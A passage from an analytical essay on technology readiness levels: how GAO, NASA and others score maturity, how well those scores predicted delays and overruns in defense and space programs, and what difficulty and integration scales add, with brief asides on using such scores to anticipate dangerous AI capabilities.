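| Milestone C | Production and deployment | 7 |

Milestone B is the official start of a major program, when the government makes its large commitments. US law bars approval until the responsible official certifies, after an independent review, that the technology has worked in a relevant environment. As GAO described the law in 2020, the official could waive this requirement for national security but had to send Congress a written explanation within 30 days.

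GAO would require a higher level at that gate, level 7. It makes an exception for cases such as space systems, which may be impractical to test in their operational environment. The required level is therefore partly a choice about how much risk to accept before spending the money.

A system has many parts at different levels, and assessors do not average them. The rule is

system level ≤ lowest level among its critical technologies.

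Suppose a system has four critical technologies at levels 9, 8, 8 and 4. Under the rule, the system can score no higher than 4, so it passes only the first gate. If the levels were averaged instead, it would score 7.25 and pass all three.

The rule sets only an upper limit, because parts that work separately may fail together. Beauchamp and Frerking give a component tested in isolation no more than level 5. To reach level 6, developers must either test the whole system or show by analysis that the connections between parts are routine and that combining the parts produces no new behavior. Developers of AI agents would find it hard to rule out new behavior, since adding tools to a model can produce abilities that neither has alone.

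The rule also doesn't account for the number of parts. A system with ten critical technologies at level 6 has the same maximum level as a system with one, although any of the ten could develop an unexpected problem. Engineers have developed separate scales for integration partly for this reason.

### Where research becomes engineering

The Pentagon's software definitions give one reason to put the line at level 3. They describe level 3 as the demonstration of "scientific feasibility", level 6 as that of "engineering feasibility" and level 7 as that of "program feasibility". If research ends once scientists know that the critical function works, it ends at level 3.

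The uranium bomb supports this view. At the end of 1942 it was already close to being a defined engineering problem, but it would have scored about 3 because physicists had measured important properties of the material and nobody had built a weapon. The plutonium bomb would have scored about the same, but its original design failed. A line at level 3 can give early warning, but it will also produce false alarms.

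By level 4, developers have shown that the basic parts work together, which removes some of the risk that parts will conflict, as on Simon's battleship. The Pentagon expects a technology to reach level 4 before paying to mature it for a particular program, which suggests that officials already see a plausible route by then.

Laboratory conditions at level 4 may hide the hardest part of a problem. In 2007 the Mars team had software that worked on recorded data but had not yet shown that the system could keep up during a real descent. A level 4 test may therefore lack the realistic conditions that a defined engineering problem requires.

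The case for level 6 has the most institutional support. Like GAO, Beauchamp and Frerking draw the line there, calling the work before it "new technology development" and the work after it "standard engineering." They base the distinction on the risk of unforeseen problems. A new design can count as standard engineering from the start if similar designs have worked in space-like conditions, or if engineers can rely on well-validated analysis, as they often can for structures and circuit layouts. This is close to the requirement that a plan's remaining unknowns be quantities the team can bound.

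Level 6 is a late warning because a prototype has already worked in realistic conditions by then. Spacecraft engineers still have years of building and testing left at this level, but someone with working software may be able to copy it and use it the same day. If an AI agent breaks into a realistic copy of a defended company network, it may need little more development to attack a real one.

A technology can become a defined engineering problem as early as level 3 if the principles are sound and the unknowns are small, and it usually has by level 6. Level 6 is a suitable threshold for a program manager. But for a safety planner, preparing too late is worse than preparing too early, so there is reason to begin at level 3 or 4, even though some technologies that reach those levels will never mature.

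### A record without a forecast

A readiness level describes past demonstrations. ISO states that the level "gives no indication of the effort and cost" of reaching the next one, and that both vary widely between technologies. GAO adds that the work needed to move from level 3 to 4 may differ greatly from the work needed to move from 6 to 7.

The Mars system took 15 years to go from level 1 to level 2, then one year to reach level 3. It took six years to go from 4 to 5, and it reached 6 and 7 in the same year. Forecasts that assumed evenly spaced levels would have been poor. The system reached level 9 in 2021. In 2005, when the last two levels had taken 16 years, extrapolating from that rate would have predicted 2053. In 2007, when the last two had taken three years, the same method would have predicted around 2014 or 2015.

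Some of those gaps probably had little to do with technical difficulty. The engineers formulated their concept in 2004 in response to a NASA call for proposals, and the system could not reach level 9 until a spacecraft was ready to land on Mars. A technology can stay at one level for years because nobody is funding it, then advance quickly when someone does.

At level 5, NASA requires developers to predict how well the technology will perform in later tests, but these predictions don't include a date.

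ISO also allows assessors to lower a technology's level if parts become obsolete, if the people with the necessary skills leave, or if developers put the technology into a more demanding system. It does not count a device as mature if its makers produced it by chance and could not reliably make another. By that standard, an AI agent that succeeded in one attack out of a hundred attempts would not have shown a mature capability, though that one attack could still do serious damage.

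## How well readiness scores have predicted trouble, and how they have misled

Program managers treat a low readiness level as a sign that a project will run late and over budget, even though the level doesn't specify a date. Since the late 1990s, several groups have compared scores with outcomes. Their results are relevant to the third premise, that assessors can read the evidence reliably, because a score is of little use to a planner unless it is related to later outcomes.

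### Evidence that low scores precede trouble

Much of the official confidence in the scale goes back to 1999, when GAO studied 23 technologies. Four came from commercial firms known for fast development, and 19 came from five weapon programs. GAO asked the managers of each technology to say, in hindsight, what level it had reached when it entered product development. It then looked at how the products had fared:

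| Product | Levels at launch | Cost growth | Schedule slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3, 3, 3, 5, 5 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant Anti-Armor Submunition | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar | 8, 8 | None | None |

The submunition was a guided weapon meant to find tanks by their sound. Its acoustic sensor existed only in paper studies when the program began, and the Army did not build a prototype of the sensor for more than six years.

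The pattern is clear, but the evidence for it is thin. The table covers 13 of the 23 technologies, from only four products. Both troubled products were weapons and the two that went smoothly were commercial, so the way the Pentagon buys weapons could explain the difference. The managers also knew how their projects had turned out, and those whose projects ran late may have remembered the technology as less mature than it seemed at the time. GAO noted that changes in scope, funding and pace had added to the Comanche's troubles.

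Comparing technologies within the Comanche program avoids some of these problems, since all five had the same customer and political troubles. The rotor and the engine started at level 5 and added little to the overruns. The integrated avionics and an infrared sensor for flying at night started at level 3, and about ten years later neither had passed level 5.

GAO left three weapon programs out of its table because they were too young to have a record, and their later history is a small test of readiness scores. The Airborne Laser, an aircraft meant to shoot down missiles, started with much less mature technologies than the other two, and the Pentagon gave it up after spending about $5 billion. The Virginia-class submarine, whose new periscope had reached level 9, entered service in 2004. The third program, a Marine Corps amphibious vehicle, had fairly mature components. Three of its technologies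 had reached level 6 before the program took them over, and in 1999 GAO named it as one of two weapon programs that were following something like good commercial practice. But the vehicle kept breaking down, and the Pentagon canceled it in 2011 after spending about $3 billion and seeing poor results in reliability tests.

Olechowski and colleagues describe a later study of 62 defense programs. Programs whose technologies had reached level 7 by the start of system development finished practically on time and on budget. Those below level 7 averaged 32% growth in development cost, 30% growth in unit cost and a 20-month delay. The difference is large, and the study covered many more programs than GAO had in 1999. But the comparison does not separate the effect of immature technology from that of ambition, because a program that accepts unproven technology is often attempting something harder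 in other ways too.

The most detailed numbers come from NASA. Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, used records of 28 NASA programs to compare the level at the start with the eventual slip. They measured slip as extra time divided by the original estimate, so a five-year program that takes nine years has slipped by 80%. They then fitted one curve to the average slip at each level and another to the worst:

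| Level at start | Average slip | Average on the fitted curve | Worst case on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 88% | 209% |
| 5 | 57% | 50% | 118% |
| 6 | 20% | 29% | 67% |
| 7 | 19% | 16% | 38% |
| 8 | 7% | 9% | 21% |

The curve for the average is

average slip = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × level),

which means that each additional level cuts the expected slip by about 43%. The range narrows as well. At every level at least one program finished almost on time, so a program starting at level 4 could expect anything from no delay to a tripling of its schedule, while one starting at level 8 faced a fifth more time at worst.

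The average observed slip falls from 57% at level 5 to 20% at level 6 and then barely changes at level 7, a step that the smooth curve does not show. This fits GAO's placement of the transition from research to engineering at level 6. But with about six programs at each level, one or two with large slips could produce the same step.

Dubos and colleagues also scored each program by averaging its components' levels, weighted by cost, and dropping the decimals, so that 4.62 became 4. Official guidance rejects this method, and data scored this way do not test the rule that a system is no more mature than its weakest critical part. El-Khoury and Kenley (2014), in *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models*, object that such averages have no mathematical meaning, since the levels give only an order and could as well be letters. The risk analyst Edmund Conrow asked experts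 to compare the levels in pairs and used their answers to rescale them. On his scale, which also tops out at about 9, level 6 became only 2.9. El-Khoury and Kenley doubt that experts can put a number on something as vague as maturity, but Conrow's results suggest that the later levels are further apart than the standard numbering implies.

### How much of the trouble the scores explain

A curve can fit averages well and still predict individual programs badly. Dubos and colleagues fitted a curve to five averages and reported an R² of 0.94, meaning that the curve accounted for 94% of the variation among those averages. They warned readers not to make too much of the figure.

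Conrow (2011) re-examined the same 28 programs in *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change*. El-Khoury and Kenley report that Conrow's own regression of schedule change on readiness gave an R² of only 0.26. When he repeated Dubos and colleagues' calculations and adjusted for the small number of data points, he got values of 0.52 and 0.02.

Averaging explains part of the gap. If readiness accounts for a share R² of the variation among single programs, and a researcher then averages them in groups of *n*, the random differences partly cancel and the fit improves to roughly

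R² ÷ (R² + (1 − R²) ÷ *n*).

With Conrow's 0.26 and groups of six, this gives about 0.68. Fitting a two-parameter curve to five points inflates the result further.

An R² of 0.26 is still useful. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, which is respectable for something as messy as a space program. But knowing the starting readiness level would reduce the typical error of a schedule forecast by only about 14%, since √(1 − 0.26) is about 0.86.

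Research on weapons went through a similar correction. *Empirical Assessment Of Technology and Design Parameters* (Katz, Sarkani and Mazzuchi, 2012) grouped 32 weapon systems by maturity, fitted the same type of curve, and reported an R² of 0.988 for schedule slip and 0.991 for growth in unit cost. A fuller analysis, *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost* (Katz, Sarkani and colleagues, 2015), found that following GAO's advice on mature technology affected schedule but not cost. The share of engineering drawings ready for release was related to both.

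Katz's dissertation of the same title reports a lack of evidence that meeting the Pentagon's own guidance changed either cost or schedule. That guidance sets the threshold at level 6, while GAO sets it at level 7. The later threshold has better statistical support, which is a problem for anyone who wants an early warning.

El-Khoury and Kenley found an apparent change at level 6 in records of 19 aeronautical technologies, 12 of them complete, but one technology, the tiltrotor, accounts for nearly all of it. They measured how widely the technologies varied in the time they still needed to reach level 9. The standard deviation of that time exceeded ten years up to level 5 and fell to 5.6 years at level 6. The tiltrotor, later used in the V-22 Osprey aircraft, took 22 years to get from level 5 to level 6. Without it, the standard deviation shrinks gradually, from about 6.4 years at level 1 to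 4.6 at level 5 and 4.4 at level 6.

These records include only technologies that eventually reached level 6 or 9, so they cannot show how often a technology at level 3 or 4 never gets that far. A planner who starts preparing at those early levels would most want to know that figure. El-Khoury and Kenley found that technologies that moved quickly through the early levels tended to keep moving quickly, and that using this history made predictions 15% more accurate than using typical times alone.

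Holding a formal readiness assessment may matter less than doing the work it examines. Azizian, Mazzuchi and colleagues (2011) surveyed 223 engineers, program managers and executives from defense programs for *A framework for evaluating technology readiness, system quality, and program performance*. Holding a formal assessment did not significantly predict system quality or program performance, but some of the engineering activities behind an assessment did. Those that predicted quality included development tests, prototypes and demonstrations of the actual system. In a dissertation of the same title, Azizian infers that formal assessments at the Pentagon's later two gates may add little if engineers have already done this work carefully.

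It is easy to read too much into this result. The survey recorded what people in the programs believed, and 223 answers may be too few to reveal a small effect. The Pentagon also required assessments, so there are few unassessed programs to compare against. And the finding concerns whether a program was assessed, so a low score could still be a sign of trouble. For AI, the result does suggest that planners should ask for the test results behind a score before they ask for the score.

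In *System Maturity Estimation During Program Execution*, Kamp and Malalla (2019) combined annual reports from GAO and the Pentagon's testing office for 48 major programs between 2007 and 2017, and inferred each program's readiness level from the tests it had completed. Programs at lower levels tended to have longer delays, even after Kamp and Malalla accounted for several other factors. Delays among the less mature systems also depended on money, the quality of the first schedule and links to other systems, while the type of system and problems with integration mattered more among the more mature ones. The study excluded canceled programs, so the worst failures are missing.

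Readiness scores can help a safety planner predict delays even if low readiness doesn't cause them. But the cause matters when planners apply the pattern to AI. If low-scoring weapon programs ran late mainly because their sponsors overpromised to win funding, the pattern would be of little use for predicting a capability that nobody had promised. All these studies also measure lateness against a plan. They help planners judge whether a schedule is credible, which is close to judging whether a problem has become a defined engineering problem, but they don't show how soon an unplanned capability will arrive.

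### Mature technologies and a late telescope

The James Webb Space Telescope launched years late and far over budget, even though its readiness scores were broadly right. In January 2007 an independent review found that nine of its ten new technologies, including the lightweight mirrors, the infrared detectors and the sunshield material, had reached level 6. The tenth, a cooler for the mid-infrared instrument, reached it in April. NASA approved construction in 2008, with a budget of about $5 billion and a launch date of June 2014. The telescope launched on December 25, 2021, at roughly double the budgeted cost.

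That is a slip of more than 120%, measured from the 2008 approval. The curve that Dubos and colleagues fitted gives a worst-case slip of 67% for a program starting at level 6.

In 2010 a review panel blamed the James Webb Space Telescope's delays and cost overruns on budgeting and program management, and found the technical work sound. NASA had approved a budget with too little money in reserve. Each time a problem came up, managers had to postpone other work to pay for it, and the postponed work cost more later. Some of the later delays came from mistakes. Technicians cleaned thruster valves with the wrong solvent, and fasteners on the sunshield's cover came loose during a test. The technology also caused some problems, since some of the infrared detectors deteriorated and NASA had to replace them.

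By 2007 the telescope was close to being a defined engineering problem, with a specific goal and principles that had been shown to work, but its launch was still almost 15 years away. A planner who took level 6 to mean that a technology was about to arrive would have raised the alarm far too early. The error should usually be smaller for AI, because software doesn't need years of construction.

### Parts missing from the list

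A readiness assessment can score every technology on its list correctly and still mislead if the list omits critical ones. When the US Navy assessed the design of its Columbia-class nuclear missile submarines in 2015, it left the electric power system, the reactor, the missile compartment and the propulsor off its list of critical technologies. In December 2017, the Government Accountability Office objected that the submarine could not meet its requirements without these systems and that several still needed development and testing.

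Much of the disagreement was about which technologies count as critical. The Navy had used Pentagon guidance that is narrower than GAO's test and covers elements that may pose a major technological risk. Assessors can therefore leave out a technology because they expect it to go well, even though the assessment is supposed to establish whether it will.

In 2018 inspectors found faulty welds in some of the missile tubes, which are part of the missile compartment. By 2024 the Navy expected the first submarine 12 to 16 months late, and it mainly blamed late deliveries of large components. The short list therefore hid real risks, but those risks did not account for most of the delay.

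Some of the most expensive work never qualifies for such a list because nothing about it seems new. GAO's 2025 assessment of weapon programs found that the Sentinel missile accounted for more than $36 billion of the growth in estimated costs since the year before. The Pentagon had already raised its estimate for Sentinel by 81% in 2024, to about $141 billion. Most of that increase came from the launch facilities and their conversion, and relatively little from the missile. Readiness levels don't measure whether an organization can rebuild hundreds of silos on schedule.

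Listing every component creates a lot of work. A consultant told Olechowski and colleagues that oil and gas companies score "every nut and bolt" in a spreadsheet, and one BP project had more than 500 component scores. At the defense company Raytheon, assessors begin with a short list but have to revisit it whenever the design changes.

The direction of the mistake matters to a safety planner. A capability looks closer than it is if assessors leave out a part that attackers need and do not have, and further away if they include a part that attackers can do without. Suppose a team decides that autonomous hacking requires an AI system to invent new kinds of attack, and scores that ability at level 3. The overall score stays at 3 even if the system can already do great damage with known methods.

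### Commitment despite low scores

In May 2003 the Pentagon approved development of the Army's Future Combat Systems, a family of new vehicles, drones and sensors joined by a wireless network. About three-quarters of its critical technologies were still immature, and the Army planned to mature them while it designed the vehicles. The estimated cost rose from about $92 billion to about $160 billion, and in 2009 the Pentagon canceled the program after spending around $18 billion.

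The scores had given good warning, but officials went ahead because they wanted the system and thought they could manage the risk. The same 1999 GAO study describes incentives that make such decisions likely. The Pentagon typically stopped paying its research organizations to develop a technology at about level 5, so developing it further required the larger budget of a weapon program. Once a program had begun, a manager who asked for another year to solve a technical problem could lose the funding for the next phase.

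Spending can mislead anyone who treats it as a sign that a capability is near. In 2003 the Army had a contractor, a schedule and tens of billions of dollars in planned funding, so an observer could reasonably have thought that the main problems were solved. The hydrogen bomb program looked much the same in 1950.

Organizations need a way to let a program pass a gate when one minor technology is behind. At BP, a project needs a waiver with 15 signatures, including those of engineers, independent verifiers and vice presidents. The Pentagon leaves the decision to the official in charge of the gate, who considers the manager's plan for reducing the risk. Olechowski and colleagues found no formal procedure at the other organizations they studied, even though technologies often miss the required level. Without a waiver procedure, organizations still make exceptions, but nobody records the reasons.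 The same problem arises when an AI developer misses or waives a threshold in its own safety policy.

### Why assessors disagree

Olechowski and colleagues interviewed engineers and managers at seven organizations: NASA, Raytheon, BP, the aircraft maker Bombardier, the tractor maker John Deere, the power company Alstom and Google's consumer hardware group. They identified 15 difficulties with readiness levels, two of which concern whether the scores can be trusted.

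Readiness scores can mislead because the people who know a technology best often have a stake in it. A manager at John Deere said that whoever favors a technology will "inevitably" rate its readiness higher than everyone else does. That person may want funding, want to avoid close outside scrutiny, or have given years to the work. Excluding such people from the assessment has a drawback, because they may be the only ones who understand the test results for a complicated technology.

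The other is the wording of the scale, whose definitions depend on terms such as "demonstration" and "validation" without stating how many tests a technology has to pass or how hard they should be. At Bombardier, one reviewer might ask for a physical test while another would accept a simulation. Alstom's divisions used at least three versions of the scale. Two groups in the same building could give different scores to a technology that passes four tests out of five without either group making a mistake.

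Changes to a proven system cause larger disagreements, and two assessors who agree on every fact could still score it four levels apart. Under NASA's guidance, a unit that has already flown keeps level 9 only if it flies again in an identical configuration and environment. In a different configuration, it drops to level 5. Taken literally, the guidance appears to mean that replacing one component could lower a whole spacecraft by several levels, but a NASA official told the interviewers that the agency was still considering the question.

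The rule that a system takes the level of its weakest part can mislead in a similar way. An engineering manager at BP described a blowout preventer, the safety device that seals an oil well, which needed new valves. Nobody had tested the valves under the sea, so they scored 3, and so did the entire device. But BP could have raised the valves to level 5 very quickly by putting them in a pressure chamber. The score of 3 was correct, but it didn't mean that years of work remained.

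Interviews can show why assessors disagree but not how often. To measure that, several people would have to score the same technologies independently from the same evidence, and researchers would have to correct for chance agreement. If two assessors each gave level 6 to half of the technologies and level 7 to the rest at random, they would agree about half the time, so an agreement rate of 60% would be only slightly better than guessing.

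The scale has also become less exact as it has spread. NASA wrote its definitions for space hardware and explained them in detail, with examples of what counts as a relevant environment. When the European Commission adopted the levels for its Horizon 2020 research program in 2014, it published a list with about one line for each level, to be used in fields as different as medicine, farming and software. "Relevant environment" is fairly clear for a part that must survive in a vacuum, but applicants had to work out for themselves what it meant for a teaching method or a piece of software.

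Funding rules added to the problem. Engineers first used readiness scores to inform each other, but many European funding calls later specified the level at which a project should start or finish. Applicants therefore had a reason to say their work was at whatever level the call required.

Companies have also changed what a readiness level means. Henike's *Technology readiness level*, based on conversations with 22 research and development organizations, reports that committees decide when a technology is ready to move on. The level mostly marks when the technology passes from one department to another, somewhere between 4 and 7. The article comes from a company that sells innovation software, so the sample may not be typical. But if any level from 4 to 7 can mean "ready to hand over", an outsider can learn little about one company from another's score.

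### Late warnings and false alarms

The third premise is only partly true. Readiness scores rank technologies usefully, and a schedule for a program that starts at level 4 deserves much less trust than one for a program that starts at level 7. But the scores are poor at predicting how late a particular program will be. There is also little reason to expect that two assessors' scores would usually differ by less than one level, especially outside the industries for which NASA wrote the definitions.

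Kamp and Malalla's model gives a rough idea of how well outsiders could judge readiness from public reports. It matched the estimated level exactly in 56% of cases and came within one level in 85%. It was better at classifying mature systems than immature ones. It correctly rated 69 of the 82 observations at level 8 or 9 as mature, but it also rated 28 of the 69 observations below level 8 as mature.

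Suppose planners think there is a 10% chance that a dangerous capability is already mature. A reading of "mature" from a method with these error rates would raise the chance to about 19%, and a reading of "immature" would lower it to about 3%. A 19% chance may be enough to justify a testing laboratory, but it is far below the 90% that a costly ban might require. Kamp and Malalla also tested the model on the same programs they fitted it to, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

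Most of the failures in the defense record made a system look closer to completion than it was, so a safety planner who relied on the same scores would get false alarms. Webb's technologies were mature long before the telescope was. The short list of critical technologies for the Columbia class made the submarine look further along than it was. The Army's commitment to Future Combat Systems had the same effect for anyone who judged that program's progress by its funding. Engineers who score a technology too high because they favor it would also cause false alarms.

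That pattern may reflect what auditors look for. GAO investigates programs that cost too much and arrive late because those waste public money. It has little reason to investigate a technology that matured faster than its score suggested. None of the 28 NASA programs finished much ahead of schedule, but programs with fixed plans and budgets seldom do. The record therefore offers plenty of evidence of overoptimism but very little about how often a low score comes just before a sudden success, which is the most harmful error for a safety planner.

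Several features of the method could cause that error. One weak component can keep a whole system's score low even if a team could fix it in a week, as with BP's valves. Assessors can list a component as critical when an attacker could work around it. An AI company that prefers a low score can insist on a strict reading of "demonstrated". Under a rule like NASA's, a developer that changes an agent's tools every few weeks could keep returning a working capability to level 5.

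## Judging how hard the remaining steps are

Managers deciding what to fund want to know where a technology stands, what the next readiness level will cost and how likely the team is to reach it. A product designer at Google told Olechowski and colleagues that cost and likelihood were the practical question, and NASA had no standard process for answering it. The power company Alstom used readiness levels to help estimate each technology's "probability of technical success", which it plotted against the expected commercial reward. On one project, BP labeled more than 500 components as low, medium or high in difficulty. Most estimates of whether a technology would advance were based on instinct.

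A technology's readiness level can be a poor guide to how hard the remaining steps are. El-Khoury and Kenley point out that a technology at level 6 may still need long and costly development, while one at level 2 may be easy to finish. They argue that risk falls as the level rises only because fewer steps remain.

Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users*, asked how much this gap mattered. They showed 113 users sets of five known problems with readiness levels, and each user picked the most and least critical problem in every set. On a scale from −5 to 5, poor treatment of how components fit together ranked as the most critical problem, with an average of 1.83. The lack of a measure for the likelihood of progress came fifth, at 0.35, and the lack of a measure for effort came seventh, at 0.26. Answers varied so much that the survey could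 not separate the problems in the middle of the ranking. Engineers have built scales for both difficulty and how well components fit together.

### Two scales of difficulty

Three years after publishing NASA's definitions of the readiness levels, Mankins (1998), in *Research & Development Degree of Difficulty*, proposed a companion scale with five levels:

| Level | Difficulty | What the team should plan to do | Stated chance of success |
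|---|---|---|---|
| I | Very low | Follow one short approach | 99% |
| II | Moderate | Follow one approach, early enough to try another | 90% |
| III | High | Pursue at least two approaches | 80% |
| IV | Very high | Pursue several, early enough to change the whole system concept | 50% |
| V | Breakthrough needed | Do basic research before refining any system concept | 10–20% |

Mankins illustrates the first four levels with a radio device for a new frequency. The job is at level I if earlier devices worked at frequencies on both sides of the new one. It is at level III if the new frequency differs by a factor of five and may require different physical principles. It is at level IV if the frequency differs by a factor of ten and the job requires completely new devices and new ways of removing heat.

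The chances refer to a "normal" research effort, which Mankins does not define. If they apply to a single approach and approaches fail independently, a program needs one approach at level II, two at level III and four at level IV to have at least a 90% chance of success. At level V it needs eleven, even at the top of the range. A program with enough money can get past level IV by funding four approaches, if there are four worth trying. At level V there may not be eleven separate ideas, and those that exist could all fail for lack of the same piece of knowledge.

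The consultant James Bilbro developed a finer scale, the advancement degree of difficulty. Bilbro (2008), in *Using the Advancement Degree of Difficulty as an input to Risk Management*, bases the levels on whether the developers have done something similar before. Here a high number is bad:

| Level | Relation to past experience | Approaches | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Outside all existing experience | None viable without basic research | 90% |
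| 8 | Similar only in the broadest sense | Several | 80% |
| 7 | Similar in some critical areas | Several | 70% |
| 6 | Similar in some critical areas | Two, for moderate confidence | 50% |
| 5 | Similar in all critical areas | Two, for high confidence | 40% |
| 4 | Similar across the board | One | 30% |
| 3 | New, but well within experience | One | 20% |
| 2 | Exists, but needs major changes | One | 10% |
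| 1 | Exists, and needs few or no changes | One | 0% |

To find the level, assessors go through the product from the whole system down to single components. For each part, they ask whether the developers have the people, skills, tools and facilities to design, make, program, test and operate it. They also use the answers to estimate the cost and time needed to prevent problems with the part.

NASA judges how hard the remaining steps are in the second half of a technology assessment, after scoring readiness. DAU, the Pentagon's university for people who buy weapons and equipment, uses a five-level scale from "Well Within" to "Breakthrough Required".

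The percentages are rough. Where two approaches are advisable, Mankins gives an 80% chance of success, while Bilbro's risks imply 50% or 60%. Bilbro also describes levels 6 and 7 as equally similar to past work, but assigns level 7 a risk 20 points higher. Neither presents data on how often projects at each level succeeded. The descriptions of each level are more useful than the numbers, because an assessor can check whether a similar device exists or how many approaches a team is funding.

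### Closer to the right question

A difficulty scale comes closer than a readiness level to measuring whether a problem is a defined engineering problem. Bilbro's comparison with past work resembles the requirement that each step rest on a demonstrated principle, and the questions about people and facilities help show whether more money would buy progress. Bilbro also connects the scale to four kinds of project uncertainty, taken from the management researchers De Meyer, Loch and Pich. In the mildest, cost, time and performance vary within a predictable range. In the next, a few known factors affect the project in predictable ways. A team can bound the unknowns in both. In the third, at least one major influence is unpredictable, and in the fourth, which they call chaos, unforeseen events dominate the project. A team facing either of the last two is still doing open research.

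The hydrogen bomb shows how difficulty can fall while readiness barely changes. Ulam and Teller's report of March 1951 was only an idea on paper, so it should hardly have raised the weapon's readiness level, but it sharply lowered the difficulty from Mankins's level V. A planner tracking only readiness would have missed this change, which led to the first test 20 months later.

Difficulty also depends on the team, and so does whether something counts as a defined engineering problem. The same reactor could be level 3 for a company that has built ten and level 8 for a newcomer.

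These scales are harder to verify. A readiness assessor can ask for a test report, but there is no test report for work that hasn't been done. Stated odds also depend on who gives them, as *Managerial Differences in Assessing Probabilities of Technical Success for R&D Projects* found for assessors with different relations to a project. Planners therefore need both measures, with the readiness score as evidence and the difficulty score as an argument that others can challenge.

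### How well the parts fit together

NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 partly because two pieces of technology used different units, one metric and one English, though each had passed its own evaluation. *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition* (Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues, 2009) uses the case to argue that the connections between technologies need their own score.

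Their integration readiness level runs from 1 to 9. At level 1, engineers have identified the connection between two technologies. At level 3, the two can exchange data that each can interpret, and at level 4, the exchange includes a check that the data received match the data sent. At level 6, the technologies can specify what they exchange, including the units, the step the orbiter lacked. At level 7, the connection meets its performance requirements, and at level 9, it has worked in real missions. Sauser and colleagues say many failed integrations never get past level 3 because engineers assume that two technologies are fully integrated once they can exchange information.

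Sauser and colleagues then combine the scores into a system readiness level between 0 and 1. They divide every readiness and integration level by 9. If *T*ⱼ is the readiness of technology *j* and *I*ᵢⱼ is the integration between technologies *i* and *j*, the score for technology *i* is

*S*ᵢ = (*I*ᵢ₁*T*₁ + *I*ᵢ₂*T*₂ + …) ÷ *n*ᵢ,

where *n*ᵢ is the number of connections it has, counting one to itself. A technology's integration with itself is always 1, and a missing connection counts as 0. The system's score is the average of the *S* values.

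A system might have two components, A at readiness level 9 and B at level 4, joined by a connection at level 7. Dividing each level by 9 gives 1, 0.44 and 0.78, respectively.

A's score = (1 × 1 + 0.78 × 0.44) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.67

B's score = (0.78 × 1 + 1 × 0.44) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.61

The system scores 0.64. Sauser and colleagues propose a table in which a score from 0.60 to 0.79 corresponds to full system development, but they were still testing its ranges against real programs.

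With two components at level 6 instead and the same connection, the system scores 0.59, which puts it back in technology development. The Pentagon's usual rule gives the opposite result, because it allows a system to enter system development if its weakest part is at level 6 but not if it has a part at level 4.

### Why ranked scores cannot be averaged

For two components, the formula simplifies to

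(*T*₁ + *T*₂) × (1 + *I*₁₂) ÷ 4.

Only the sum of the two readiness levels counts, so a pair at 9 and 4 scores higher than a pair at 6 and 6, however good or bad the connection is. This result depends on treating the levels as quantities, although they are only ranks.

Any renumbering that keeps the order is equally valid. Suppose an engineer thinks that the step from level 4 to level 5, where a technology leaves the laboratory, is three times as large as the others. The levels from 1 to 9 then become 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11:

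| Pair of components | Average on the usual numbering | Average after renumbering | Weakest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 9 and 4 | 6.5 | 7.5 | Level 4 |
| Levels 6 and 6 | 6.0 | 8.0 | Level 6 |

The ranking reverses even though the components haven't changed. Conrow's rescaling, which puts most of the distance near the top of the scale, has the opposite effect, giving the mixed pair an average of about 5.1 and the even pair 2.9. The comparison of averages therefore depends more on the numbering than on the system. The lowest level stays the same under any renumbering because finding it requires only the order of the levels.

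Kujawski (2010), in *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index*, gives an example with three technologies at levels 9, 6 and 6. The connection between the first two is at level 1, meaning that engineers have barely described it. The formula gives the system a score of 0.52, which doesn't show that this one connection could make the whole system fail. When Kujawski adds a perfect connection between the first and third technologies, the third one's score rises to 0.73, above the 0.67 that its own readiness would justify. Component B's score above rises in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.61, because its neighbor is mature.

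The presentation compares this with the mortgage pools that failed in the financial crisis. Michael Lewis explains in *The Big Short* that a pool of borrowers who all have credit scores of 615 is much safer than one split between 550 and 680, even though the average is the same. Kujawski would report the lowest technology level and the lowest connection level side by side, here 6 and 1, or count how many parts are at each level. He acknowledges that neither method predicts cost or schedule.

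Sauser and colleagues compared their score to a student's grade point average. They said it can track one system over time, but warned that using it to compare two systems is questionable. Kujawski replied that good grades can make up for bad ones, whereas a weak critical technology should stop a project. Sauser defended the method in an email that Kujawski reproduced, saying it had worked well for customers. That is possible if the customers used it to find weak parts and ignored the total. Kujawski later objected, in *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level* (2013), that several major defense programs had adopted the score without adequate scrutiny.

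Other users also had doubts. Engineers at John Deere tried the calculation on one project and gave it up because "it didn't work", as one of them told Olechowski and colleagues. Bilbro and Yang's *A comprehensive overview of techniques for measuring system readiness* (2009) reports that Britain's Ministry of Defence used integration levels at first, then rejected them and chose a profile that shows how far each discipline, such as training or safety, has progressed. The system score is still in use, however. Popovich's *The TRA Tool* (2025) describes software that calculates it for spacecraft, but warns that the definitions of its levels "don't always match the math".

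Difficulty scores express probabilities of success, which could be multiplied to give the chance that every part of a system succeeds, provided that the probabilities were accurate and the parts independent. Readiness scores cannot be used this way because they are ranks, and multiplying ranks is meaningless.

### Sorting the abilities that AI still lacked

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Adam Khoja and Laura Hiscott, October 2025) is close to a difficulty assessment for AI. It starts from a definition of AGI that Khoja and others had published, which requires a system to match a well-educated adult in ten broad abilities, each worth a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%.

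Khoja and Hiscott then judged what each missing ability would take. "Business-as-usual" work is incremental research and engineering. A "standard breakthrough" is on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, which worked through a problem before answering. A "paradigm shift" is on the scale of the pre-trained transformer, the design behind modern language models.

| Missing ability | Evidence in October 2025 | Judged to need |
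|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of a spatial test, people 88.9% | Business as usual |
| Understanding the physical world | Best models barely beat chance at judging whether videos were physically plausible | Business as usual, tentatively |
| Reasoning about new problems | Close to people on text, weaker on pictures | Business as usual |
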